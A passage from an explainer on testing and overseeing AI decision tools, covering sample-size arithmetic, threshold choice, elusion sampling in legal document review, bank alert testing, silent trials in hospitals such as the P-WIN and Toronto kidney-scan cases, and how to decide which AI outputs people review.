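| 5 points | 139 | 6,950 | 139,000 |
| 3 points | 385 | 19,250 | 385,000 |

Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, turned the version of this formula that includes prevalence into a chart that researchers can read with a ruler. They point out that halving the margin of error quadruples the number of cases needed. They also cite a survey of 40 diagnostic accuracy studies in leading eye journals, which found that only one study reported calculating a sample size in advance.

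The formula is easy to misapply. *Neonatal sepsis*, a study of a blood test in newborns, calculated that it needed 38 babies with confirmed sepsis but recruited only 75 babies, which is enough only if about half of them had the condition. The protocol behind *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* required 1,463 participants, a number the researchers could not reproduce from the protocol's assumptions. They recalculated it as 1,383 for sensitivity and only 82 for specificity, because people without an infection are much easier to find. A tool that flags several conditions must be tested on enough true cases of each, but the protocol had used an average prevalence across all the infections the test detects, so 1,383 participants might still include very few with the rarest ones.

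Suppose the software flags 125 of the 139 arrests. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 94%. If the centre requires at least 85%, the estimate meets the requirement but the lower end of the interval does not. The centre should decide before it sees the result whether the estimate or the whole interval has to meet the requirement.

The same calculation applies to subgroups. If 5% of the arrests involve callers who speak little English, the test contains about seven such cases. Software that catches six of them has a measured sensitivity of 86%, but the interval runs from 42% to nearly 100%. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* uses the example of a hospital testing chest X-ray software, and recommends recording such a result as an evidence gap, not as a sign of safety. The hospital might then ask radiologists to check that group's images more closely,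 or stop using the software to set the images' priority.

A test with no failures needs a different calculation. If a tool fails at a rate f, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% confidence upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 cases without a failure, the limit is about 1%.

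A tool that scores perfectly on a small test may still miss cases in use. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (Saha and Edgcomb, 2026) describes an LLM that screens clinical notes for signs of self-harm in young patients. It missed none of the 50 positive notes in the development set, but by the rule of three it could still miss up to 6% of such notes. Repeated runs gave identical results, which is evidence of stability but does not make the sample any larger. The notes were also synthetic, and the researchers had used them to refine the instructions, so performance on real notes could easily be worse. They sensibly kept another 200 notes for the final evaluation.

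### Choosing the threshold

If the tool gives probabilities, the deployer should first check their calibration. If 20 of 400 past calls (5%) with a stated risk of 10% were cardiac arrests, the tool's estimates in that range are twice the actual rate.

With well-calibrated probabilities, the threshold follows from the costs. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Flagging a call with probability p costs (1 − p) × F on average, and leaving it unflagged costs p × M. These are equal at:

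p = F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the centre should flag every call with a risk above 5%. But if the tool gives risks twice as high as the true ones, this threshold will flag every call with a true risk above 2.5%, as though a miss were 39 times as bad as a false alarm.

Many tools produce scores that are not probabilities, as the Epic Sepsis Model does. The deployer can then count the errors at each threshold and add up their costs. Here are invented results for 10,000 past calls, 200 of them cardiac arrests, with costs in units of one false alarm:

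| Threshold | Arrests missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss equals 10 false alarms | If it equals 20 | If it equals 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 1,900 | 2,500 |
| Middle | 40 | 700 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 2,700 |
| High | 80 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 4,200 |

The best threshold is different for each of the three ratios. The ratio is a judgment about how much a delayed response to one patient matters compared with unnecessary questions to others, so nobody can calculate it from the calls. The centre's managers and clinicians have to make that judgment, and writing it down lets other people challenge it.

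Researchers often avoid the question by choosing the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This implicitly weights misses against false alarms according to prevalence. In the example, 9,800 calls are not arrests and 200 are, so the index treats one miss as equal to 49 false alarms and favours the low threshold. Saha and Edgcomb used the index for two tasks, although they considered misses more important when looking for self-harm and gave more weight to false alerts when looking for patients who had stopped taking their medication.

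In the breast-screening study, the researchers chose a threshold to favour sensitivity, and the AI found more cancers but also called back more women. A later analysis suggested that matching human readers' specificity could have reduced false positives while keeping cancer detection competitive. However, a threshold chosen after seeing the results will usually perform better on those cases than on new ones. A deployer can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold on one set of past cases and measuring performance on another.

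Some deployers cannot make every adjustment they want. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends adjusting the threshold where necessary, but recalibrating the tool only if the product supports it and the law permits it.

The last step is to compare the results with pass marks that the deployer set before the test. A test with several measures, thresholds and subgroups produces dozens of numbers, and a manager who has already signed the contract can probably find one that looks satisfactory. For the dispatch centre, sensible pass marks would include a minimum sensitivity, a maximum number of false alarms per shift, and a minimum number of arrests that the software flagged and dispatchers missed.

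### Checking the documents that lawyers discard

US lawyers have used a version of this test for years. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have millions to search. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents, reviewers read those at the top, and the software learns from their decisions and ranks the rest again. This repeats until reviewers find few responsive documents, and the remaining documents go unread. Lawyers call sensitivity "recall", meaning the share of all responsive documents that the review finds.

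To estimate what they have missed, lawyers often draw an elusion sample, a random selection from the discarded documents. The elusion rate is the share of that sample that turns out to be responsive. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, uses a hypothetical collection of five million documents to show how misleading this can be:

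| Group | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked non-responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody reviewed | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

The elusion rate is 40 out of 2,000, or 2%. If the lawyers sample only the unread documents and assume that the reviewers made no mistakes, they estimate recall as 250,000 ÷ (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives an estimate of 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. The reviewers read and wrongly rejected most of the missing documents, and an elusion sample excludes documents they have read.

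The article comes from an adviser to plaintiffs' lawyers, who usually want more documents, and the 40% error rate in the second group is high, but the problem also appears in real reviews. ACEDS cites a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, Grossman and colleagues in which the elusion method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. In the Redgrave study, a team of 24 reviewers using active learning had an apparent recall of 100% on its elusion sample. The expert's blind sample of the whole collection put the team's recall at 64% and that of a generative AI tool reviewing the same documents at 88%. The sample contained only 73 responsive documents, so the margins of error are about 11 percentage points for the team and 7 or 8 for the AI.

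Courts have begun to require the wider sample. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a dispute over insulin prices in which Express Scripts proposed its own review method. According to ACEDS, the judge was reluctant to dictate validation measures but found the company's elusion-based plan potentially unreliable and ordered a sample from the full set of documents.

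In a lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna, both sides proposed a detailed version of this test in their *Stipulated Order Regarding Use of Technology Assisted Review* (2025). Cigna would sample 250 documents that its reviewers had marked responsive, 250 that they had rejected and withheld, and 250 that they had rejected but produced because they belonged with a responsive document, such as an email and its attachment. It would add 1,000 documents that the software had excluded from review. A lawyer familiar with the case would label all 1,750 in a single batch, without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had marked it before. The estimated number of responsive documents in each group is its size multiplied by the share of its sample that the lawyer marks responsive, and recall is then:

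recall = responsive documents produced ÷ all responsive documents

The order presumes that a review with an estimated recall of 75% is reasonable, although the other side may present evidence that it is not. It also requires an exact confidence interval for the excluded documents, because a small sample can represent a very large set. If a sample of 1,000 excluded documents contained no responsive ones, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 12,000 missed documents in a set of four million.

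In July 2026, the parties in *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright case about training data, agreed to a protocol specifically for generative AI. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the central test is a random sample of documents that the AI excluded, large enough for 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%. If no rate is assumed in advance, the sample-size formula uses p = 0.5 and gives 2,401 documents. Twigger notes in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that many reviews accept a margin of 5 points, which requires about one-sixth as many documents.

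An elusion sample works better here than in active learning because the AI itself marks documents as non-responsive, so the pile that lawyers sample includes the responsive documents it missed. But the 3% limit is a weak test when responsive documents are rare. If only 2% of a collection is responsive, an AI that marked every document as non-responsive would have an elusion rate of 2% and pass with a recall of zero. The other side would notice, because the protocol requires the parties to report recall, precision and the overall share of responsive documents. According to Twigger, though, the trigger for requiring the parties to discuss and correct the problem is an elusion rate above 3%.

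Such figures may never be disclosed if the parties have not agreed to share them. In the same month, a judge in the same court district refused to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates for its generative AI review (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*). The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents, about 204,000, and the judge wanted evidence of a specific deficiency. That standard is hard to meet without an elusion estimate, which is one of the main ways to find a deficiency.

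### Sampling on both sides of a bank's alert line

Banks must report customers whose activity suggests money laundering or other crime, and they use software to decide which activity an investigator should examine. A simple rule might raise an alert when a customer deposits more than $9,000 in cash in a week. To test the threshold, a bank draws past cases from just above and just below it, which the industry calls above-the-line and below-the-line testing.

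Suppose that last year 3,000 weekly totals fell between $9,000 and $10,000, and 5,000 fell between $8,000 and $9,000. The bank mixes 300 from each band so that the investigators don't know which ones caused an alert. They judge that 30 of the 300 from the upper band deserved a report, compared with 6 of the 300 from the lower band. At that rate, the rule would have missed about 100 reportable cases in the lower band. Lowering the alert threshold from $9,000 to $8,000 would catch them but add 5,000 alerts, or 50 for each reportable case.

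Whether that is worthwhile depends, again, on the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. If the investigators had found nothing worth reporting in the sample above the line, the bank might consider raising the threshold. If they had found nothing below the line, the true rate could still be up to 1% by the rule of three, or 50 missed cases in the band.

This test is good at showing whether a threshold is roughly right, but it doesn't measure the rule's overall sensitivity. A launderer who divides $9,500 equally among ten accounts deposits $950 in each, far below the band that the bank examined. A random sample of all unflagged activity, like an elusion sample, could include such cases, but if they make up one in 10,000, the bank would have to examine 30,000 to expect three. Sampling near the threshold lets investigators spend their time on the cases most likely to change it. The bank needs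 other methods to look for schemes that the rule wasn't designed to catch.

### What past cases leave out

Even a large test can miss rare failures. If the dispatch centre's software processes all 6,950 calls without crashing, the crash rate could still be about one in 2,300. At that rate, a centre that takes 500,000 calls a year might have more than 200 crashes annually. Testers can add artificial examples of rare events, as the respiratory-panel researchers planned to do with archived and contrived specimens. These examples show whether a tool can handle a problem that somebody has thought of, but not how often the problem will occur.

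Past records also omit some of the outcomes that matter most. If a dispatcher decided that a call was not urgent and sent no ambulance, no crew recorded whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. The calls that staff misjudged are therefore the most likely to have a missing or wrong label, much like untreated sepsis under Sepsis-3. Similarly, bank investigators label activity as suspicious but usually don't learn whether a crime took place. Successful intervention also hides outcomes. If a doctor treats an infection early enough to prevent sepsis, a flag on that patient will look like a false alarm in the records.

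Old recordings cannot show how dispatchers will respond to the software. A dispatcher may act on early flags, ignore later ones after a run of false alarms, or listen less carefully because the software is also monitoring the call. A silent trial, which runs the software on live calls but hides its flags from dispatchers, can check whether the software receives its data in time. Its effect on dispatchers can only be measured once they see the flags.

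## Running a tool silently before anyone acts on it

In a silent trial, which hospitals also call shadow mode, the software has to handle live data, but its output is hidden and doesn't affect anyone's treatment. A bank can test a tool on payments in the same way, and a company with a chatbot can log which answers a guardrail would have blocked. Most of the published experience comes from healthcare.

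### The steps, in one intensive care unit

From January to April 2026, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia ran a silent trial of a tool in its intensive care unit of about 100 beds. The tool estimates the risk that a child will soon deteriorate badly enough to need, for example, resuscitation or an unplanned breathing tube (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026, *P-WIN deployment*).

The team began by connecting P-WIN to live records. Every 30 minutes, P-WIN collected data for 550 variables, mostly drugs, laboratory results and bedside measurements. The standard interface for medical records did not supply a live list of the unit's patients or a record of the drugs they had received, so the team also had to use Epic's own connections. Predictions went to a research server that clinicians did not see.

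A good log records failures as well as scores. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that runs silent trials of AI for pathology slides. It searches for new cases on a schedule, sends each slide to the model once and records what happened. If the search misses an eligible patient, that patient never gets a score, and an accuracy figure based only on scored cases leaves out the missed patient.

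The log also shows whether results arrive in time. In Philadelphia, a full round of predictions took a median of 8 minutes, and only 0.4% took longer than the half-hour between rounds. Some data requests failed, and the software then used the last values it had retrieved, if there were any. A nurse would have no reason to doubt a score based on old values, because it looks like any other score. Tweedy and colleagues want to fix this problem before clinicians use the tool.

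Running a tool silently on live cases can also expose a mistake in the earlier test on past cases. *DEPLOYR* (2023), a framework for running models inside medical record systems, warns about tests that exclude patients for reasons nobody could have known at the time of the prediction. For instance, if developers left out everyone who went home within a day, their model would make predictions for those patients for the first time in live use.

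Data problems show up immediately in a silent trial, but the trial has to last until enough outcomes have arrived. In the systems that *Validation is not enough* (2026) examined, outcomes became available days to months after the predictions.

The hospital could then compare P-WIN's hidden alerts with what happened to the children. P-WIN flagged 73% of 99 serious events between 1 and 24 hours in advance. The hospital's existing rule-based tool flagged 39%, and staff flagged 23% at the meetings they held every 12 hours to identify high-risk children. But only 4% of P-WIN's alerts were correct.

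The team had chosen a threshold that caught 80% of events in records from 2021 and 2022. The drop to 73% may not be real, since that figure's 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 81%. P-WIN also raised more alerts than the rule-based tool. When the team raised the threshold so that both tools produced the same number of alerts, P-WIN still caught 61% of events.

The trial was less informative about fairness. P-WIN caught 83% of events among white patients and 57% among Black patients. The interval for Black patients runs from 33% to 81%, so the trial could easily have missed a serious disparity. Tweedy and colleagues are therefore too generous when they call the model fair because the difference was not statistically significant.

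Pass marks are more useful if the hospital also decides in advance what to do if the tool misses one. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) recommends writing down a response for each limit, such as restricting the tool's use or not deploying it. The Philadelphia team is considering a tiered launch, in which only the highest scores interrupt staff and lower ones appear on a display.

### The hydronephrosis model

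A silent trial in 2020 at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto exposed a much more serious failure. Researchers there had built a model that used two ultrasound images to predict whether a child with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage, would eventually need surgery. Most affected infants never need it, but doctors usually follow them with repeated ultrasound scans for several years, and some undergo invasive tests.

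*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a model that assesses kidney scans. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on past images. From August to December 2020, a separate team ran it on new patients' scans while clinicians treated those patients as usual. Its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. Its sensitivity was 100%, but only because it flagged every kidney.

The researchers had several possible explanations for the model's poor performance. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but giving the model each child's age and affected side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The new images also looked different, and they were PNGs, while the training images were JPEGs. JPEG compression discards some fine detail, and the model had presumably learned to rely on the traces this leaves.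 Putting the new images through the original processing steps did not help, but saving them as JPEGs and reloading them did.

| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, with age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, also saved as JPEGs | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

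The researchers had tried several changes on the same scans, so the 0.85 was not an independent result. They retrained the model on the old and new scans together and ran a second silent trial with 711 observations from 202 children. The AUC recovered fully, but the model flagged 46% of unobstructed kidneys, up from 31% in the original test, and only about one flag in five was correct.

The threshold is part of the reason. The researchers aimed for 90% sensitivity because missing an obstruction can do serious harm, but the model reached 97% on the new scans. A somewhat higher threshold would probably have reduced the false alarms. The true margins of error are wider than the published ones because the researchers counted repeated scans of the same child as separate cases.

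Another test on the hospital's archived images would probably have missed the fault, because those images were JPEGs too. If the hospital had gone straight to active use, clinicians would have received a warning about every infant.

Khondker, Hua and colleagues (2025) later tested this type of model on patients from Toronto, Stanford and Philadelphia in *Longitudinal image-based prediction of surgical intervention in infants with hydronephrosis*. Surgery rates were 12%, 5% and 67% respectively, which suggests the hospitals selected patients differently or had different reasons for operating. The researchers said their findings should not be extended beyond their own institution, and that nobody should use the model to discharge a child or recommend surgery without clinical expertise.

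### What other silent trials measured

Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, searched for silent trials published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, 75 of which met their criteria. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC or positive predictive value. Far fewer described checking the tool's output against what was clinically true of the patients, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The articles also included relatively little about how people would use the tools or what patients and staff thought of them.

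The Toronto team did more than most on both counts, reviewing charts to find out which children had surgery and surveying families. Of the 44 who responded, 68% supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others feared it would replace contact with the doctor.

The published trials may also give too favourable a picture, because hospitals have little reason to write up a model they dropped during the silent phase. Melissa McCradden, who worked on the Toronto trial, calls this phase the "algorithm graveyard" in Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*.

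McCradden now leads CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international group developing guidance for silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue that healthcare lacks evidence of how tools perform where staff will use them, and that a silent trial can supply this evidence without affecting care. A silent trial can also help a hospital choose thresholds, check data security and test how the tool fits into daily work. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), McCradden says the group would ultimately like silent trials to be mandatory when healthcare organisations adopt AI tools.

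The Toronto case supports this, since a simple check prevented an obvious failure. But there are still no formal guidelines on how to run a silent trial, and without them a hospital could satisfy a mandate by logging scores for a month and reporting an AUC. CANAIRI also wants trials to cover human factors, law, economics and environmental effects, which would make them more useful but even harder for a small hospital to run.

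### How acting on alerts changes the outcomes

Silent trials also produce outcome data that become hard to obtain after launch. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of them would deteriorate under usual care. Once the tool is in active use, staff treat the flagged patients and prevent half of those cases:

| | Silent trial | Active use |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
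| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The tool is as good as before, but it looks worse because its alerts worked. If treatment prevented every case among the flagged patients, both measures would fall to zero.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and the positive predictive value by about 65%. They also derived a correction, which in terms of patient numbers is:

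true PPV = observed PPV + (cases prevented because of the tool ÷ patients flagged)

In the example, this gives 20% + 20/100, or 40%. But the hospital can't count the cases that treatment prevented. It has to estimate them from how well the treatment works, adjusting for everything that influences both who receives it and who deteriorates, and it can never be sure that it has included every such factor.

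A hospital could instead hide the alerts for a random group of patients after launch. That would give data unaffected by clinicians' responses to the alerts, but Ansari and colleagues point out that it may put those patients at risk once clinicians have come to rely on the tool. A silent trial collects the data before clinicians start relying on it.

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a lender that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because a model predicts default, and the higher payments then cause the default. In intensive care, doctors may withdraw treatment because a model predicts that the patient will die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can remain accurate after launch while its use harms patients, and that if it becomes worse at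 separating high-risk from low-risk patients, this may be a sign that it is helping them. A manager who looks only at accuracy after launch could therefore retire a useful tool or keep a harmful one.

Data from a silent run are cleaner, but like past records they omit events that usual care prevented. In Philadelphia, staff presumably took extra care of the children they had identified at their meetings, and so prevented some of those children's events. A larger share of the remaining events would then be ones the meetings had failed to anticipate. The 23% may therefore understate how good the staff were at spotting children at risk, and exaggerate P-WIN's advantage.

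### Objections to staying silent

P-WIN raised alerts before eight of the ten cardiac arrests in its trial, and no clinician saw the alerts. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a silent test of a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness. Within a year, 22 of them had used homelessness services. The researchers calculated that acting on the list would have brought help to 17 people the existing system missed.

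Nobody knows whether the Philadelphia alerts would have saved any of those children, and the hospital did not know at the start that P-WIN would perform well. The Toronto model had also looked good on past cases. But this uncertainty becomes a weaker reason to withhold alerts as favourable results accumulate, so a silent trial needs rules for ending early, as clinical trials have. According to *In Global Health Research, Is It Legitimate To Stop Clinical Trials Early* (2009), a monitoring board may stop a trial because the treatment is causing harm, because it is working better than expected, or because the trial can no longer give a clear answer. A hospital could end the silent phase once a tool has clearly passed or can no longer pass. It should set the dates of these checks beforehand, because a team that looks at the results every day will eventually see good results that are due to chance.

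Silent running also does not show how staff will respond to alerts, as Tweedy and colleagues acknowledge. The usual solution is a short supervised launch. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026), a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends a pilot to check whether alerts reach the right people, whether clinicians understand them and why clinicians override them. A study with a concurrent comparison group should then measure the effect on patients. For AI agents that can act within a hospital's systems, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (2026) recommends a pilot with human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback.

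The cost of a silent trial is hard to estimate. P-WIN ran on a single processor core, so computing power is not the main expense. Kwong and colleagues say a silent trial needs AI expertise, close cooperation between clinicians and researchers, and a senior clinician who can secure funding. STEP may reduce the programming, since three institutions have used its core software, but each site still has to build and check its own data connections. A hospital that goes on to use the tool in care will need most of those connections anyway, so much of the work is wasted only if the hospital rejects the tool.

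Small organisations also have too few cases. Philadelphia recorded 99 events in 90 days, and a unit with a tenth as many would need about two and a half years to reach 99. It could pool results with similar hospitals, or run the tool silently for a few weeks to check data and timing while using past cases to measure accuracy. Even a few weeks would be enough to catch a fault like Toronto's, because flags would appear on every patient within days.

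## Deciding which outputs a person must review

Once staff can see a tool's output and act on it, the deployer has to decide which outputs a person checks, and when. A law firm can check every citation in an AI-drafted brief before filing it, because there may be only thirty. A bank that screens a million payments a day can't check them all, so it might have people check only the payments the tool is unsure about, or let every decision take effect and check a random sample the next morning. A deployer can also start by checking every output, then check fewer as evidence accumulates that the tool is reliable.

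Which outputs a person must review depends partly on whether staff can undo a mistake. Checking a sample afterwards may reveal that a tool is failing, but it comes too late for the people in the sample. That may be acceptable for a payment held for an hour, but not for a cardiac arrest ranked too low. Waiting for a second person's approval would also delay the response to an emergency call, so the dispatcher has to be the reviewer.

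People who use monitoring tools often review only the flagged cases. At Tufts, the model did not flag 13 of every 33 sepsis cases, so clinicians could not have found those cases by reviewing flags, even if they had judged every flag perfectly. A hospital has to sample unflagged cases to find such misses, as lawyers do with discarded documents.

### What review adds

Suppose a tool decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. The deployer sends reviewers the 300 cases on which the tool seemed least sure, and these contain 70 of the 100 errors. Nobody checks the other 700, of which 670 are right. The overall result then depends on how often the reviewed cases come out right:

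| Reviewed cases that come out right | Right among the 300 reviewed | Right among the 700 not reviewed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 670 | 97% |
| 90% | 270 | 670 | 94% |
| 77% | 230 | 670 | 90% |
| 70% | 210 | 670 | 88% |

If reviewers are right on 70% of the cases they receive, the deployer has paid for 300 reviews and got worse results than the tool gives alone. Review helps only if people do better than the tool on those cases. The tool had already got 230 of the 300 right, so reviewers need to get about 77% right just to match it. Even perfect reviewers can't raise overall accuracy above 97%, because 30 errors are in cases that nobody checks.

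Most of the benefit comes from choosing the right cases. If the deployer picked 300 cases at random, they would contain about 30 errors, and reviewers who were right 90% of the time would leave overall accuracy at 90%. Reviewing all 1,000 cases at that success rate would also give 90%, four percentage points less than reviewing 300 well-chosen ones. More review is therefore not automatically safer, although this comparison slightly understates the accuracy of full review, because people would probably do better than 90% on the easy cases.

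A deployer can estimate its reviewers' success rate by giving them past cases with known answers, along with the tool's output as they would see it at work. The estimate needs a margin of error. If reviewers get 54 of 60 cases right, their measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could be as low as about 81%. That would lower the overall figure in the example to 91%.

### The READY framework

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this arithmetic into a procedure for deciding how much review an AI agent needs. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a database search. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, an AI company.

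The deployer first sets a reliability target, the share of cases that must be correct after any human review. It runs the agent on representative cases with known answers and randomly splits the cases into two halves. It uses the first half to find the policy that meets the target with the least human review, then tests that policy unchanged on the second half. The policy qualifies only if its 95% lower confidence bound reaches the target, so an estimate slightly above the target isn't enough. If the deployer changes the policy after seeing the result, it must test the new version on new cases.

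The policy in the researchers' own study is simple. The agent states how confident it is in each answer, and any answer below a threshold goes to a person. The cost per case is:

cost = cost of running the agent + share of cases reviewed × cost of one review

For a given agent, the policy with the least review costs the least. A deployer can test many review thresholds on the same saved answers, because the threshold doesn't affect what the agent has already written. But if people can correct the agent partway through a task, its later steps may change, so the deployer has to run or simulate the task separately for each policy.

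Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 750 clinical-audit questions, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An agent had to search the patient's record, apply the relevant clinical standard and answer yes, no or one of two versions of "indeterminate". The researchers tested 16 systems, using 375 cases to choose each policy and 375 to test it. They set the target at 76% and assumed that reviewed cases would come out right 90% of the time. Four of the systems illustrate the range of results:

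| System | Accuracy alone | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability with review | 95% lower bound | Lowest reviewer success rate that would qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but over 1,000 audits GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews. At half an hour each, that is 48 hours of a clinician's time. The main reason is that Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicts whether its answers are right, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 systems, this AUC had almost no relationship with accuracy, so a hospital can't infer the review workload from a ranking of models by accuracy. None of the systems' stated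 confidence predicted correctness very well, with AUCs ranging from 0.56 to 0.71.

The gap of roughly ten percentage points is less exact than it looks because some systems use only a few different confidence values, which limits the deployer's choice of thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence better predicted its errors, yet 61.9% of Qwen's outputs needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen's nearest usable threshold raised its reliability far past the target, which required extra review. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

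Gemini-3.1-Pro is the extreme case. It used only five confidence values, and the only threshold that met the requirement on the first half of the cases was one that sent every case to review. A hospital using it this way would still pay a clinician for every audit.

GLM-5.2 failed for the opposite reason. Its policy sent so few cases to people that even perfect reviewers would have added only about one percentage point, and its lower bound was 3.5 points below the target. The researchers had tried to prevent such shortfalls by choosing thresholds that beat the target by five points on the first half of the data. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies qualified with this margin and 46% without it. A deployer that picks the policy with the least human review that just meets its target on past cases should therefore expect it to fall short about half the time.

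### How reviewer quality limits the result

No clinician reviewed any of the escalated cases in this study, so the 90% success rate is purely an assumption. It also sets a ceiling. Overall reliability is an average of two rates, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

reliability = share not reviewed × accuracy on those cases + share reviewed × reviewer success rate

Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracy on reviewed and unreviewed cases, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. In the earlier example, the tool was right on 96% of unreviewed cases, so the total could exceed the reviewers' 90%. In the READY study, the unreviewed answers were less than 90% accurate at every threshold, so no threshold could raise the total above 90%. Sending more cases to review only moved it closer to that figure.

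A target of 76% is also low for medicine, since it allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong. When the researchers raised it to 85%, people had to review more than 90% of cases with every system. Selective review therefore saved almost no work, even at a target below what many hospitals would consider acceptable. A hospital that wanted 95% would need better reviewers or an agent whose confident answers were much more accurate.

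The assumed 90% reviewer accuracy may also be too high. Cases that confuse the agent may be hard for people too, so reviewers might do worse on escalated cases than on typical ones. The last column of the table gives the reviewer accuracy each policy requires. Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but the policy for another system, GPT-5.6-Luna, would fail at 88%. A deployer should measure its reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases before relying on any of these policies.

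READY's basic target counts all errors equally, although missing a kidney injury in an audit may be much worse than reporting one that didn't happen. The framework also allows a separate limit on severe errors. A simpler precaution is to have a person review certain kinds of output, such as any that would stop a patient's treatment, however confident the tool is.

### Reviewing part of a case

Sometimes a person needs to check only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, consider an AI that scores every part of a long document and a human expert who has time to score only a few. They work out which parts the expert should take. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about one part is:

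value = (effect on the outcome)² × variation in human scores that the AI's scores don't predict

Suppose a bank wants to know how suspicious a customer's activity is and has an AI score three parts of the file from 0 to 10. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Part of the file | Unpredicted variation in human scores | Effect on the outcome | Value of asking a person |
|---|---|---|---|
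| Identity documents | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Customer's explanation for the money | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Completeness of the paperwork | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The investigator should read the customer's explanation. This would be true even if the AI scored everyone's identity documents three points too low, because the bank could correct that constant error by adding three points. The size of the disagreement between people and the AI is therefore a poor guide to which outputs a person must review. Importance alone is also a poor guide, since the identity documents matter most here but the AI already predicts what a person would conclude from them.

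Tan and colleagues tested the rule on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence. Human scores on three well-chosen aspects, combined with AI scores, predicted a paper's average review score almost as well as human scores on all ten. Choosing aspects by importance alone or by disagreement gave substantially worse predictions.

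The test used reviews of papers, which differ from the work of the four sectors discussed here. An LLM extracted the human scores from existing reviews, whose writers had not been asked to score the chosen aspects. The researchers say this probably made the predictions look more accurate than they would be in practice. A deployer can still use the rule if it has past files in which experts scored every part. A simple rule may be enough, because the best three aspects were the same for every paper. A bank that found the same pattern could give its investigators a short, fixed checklist.

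### Loosening review in stages

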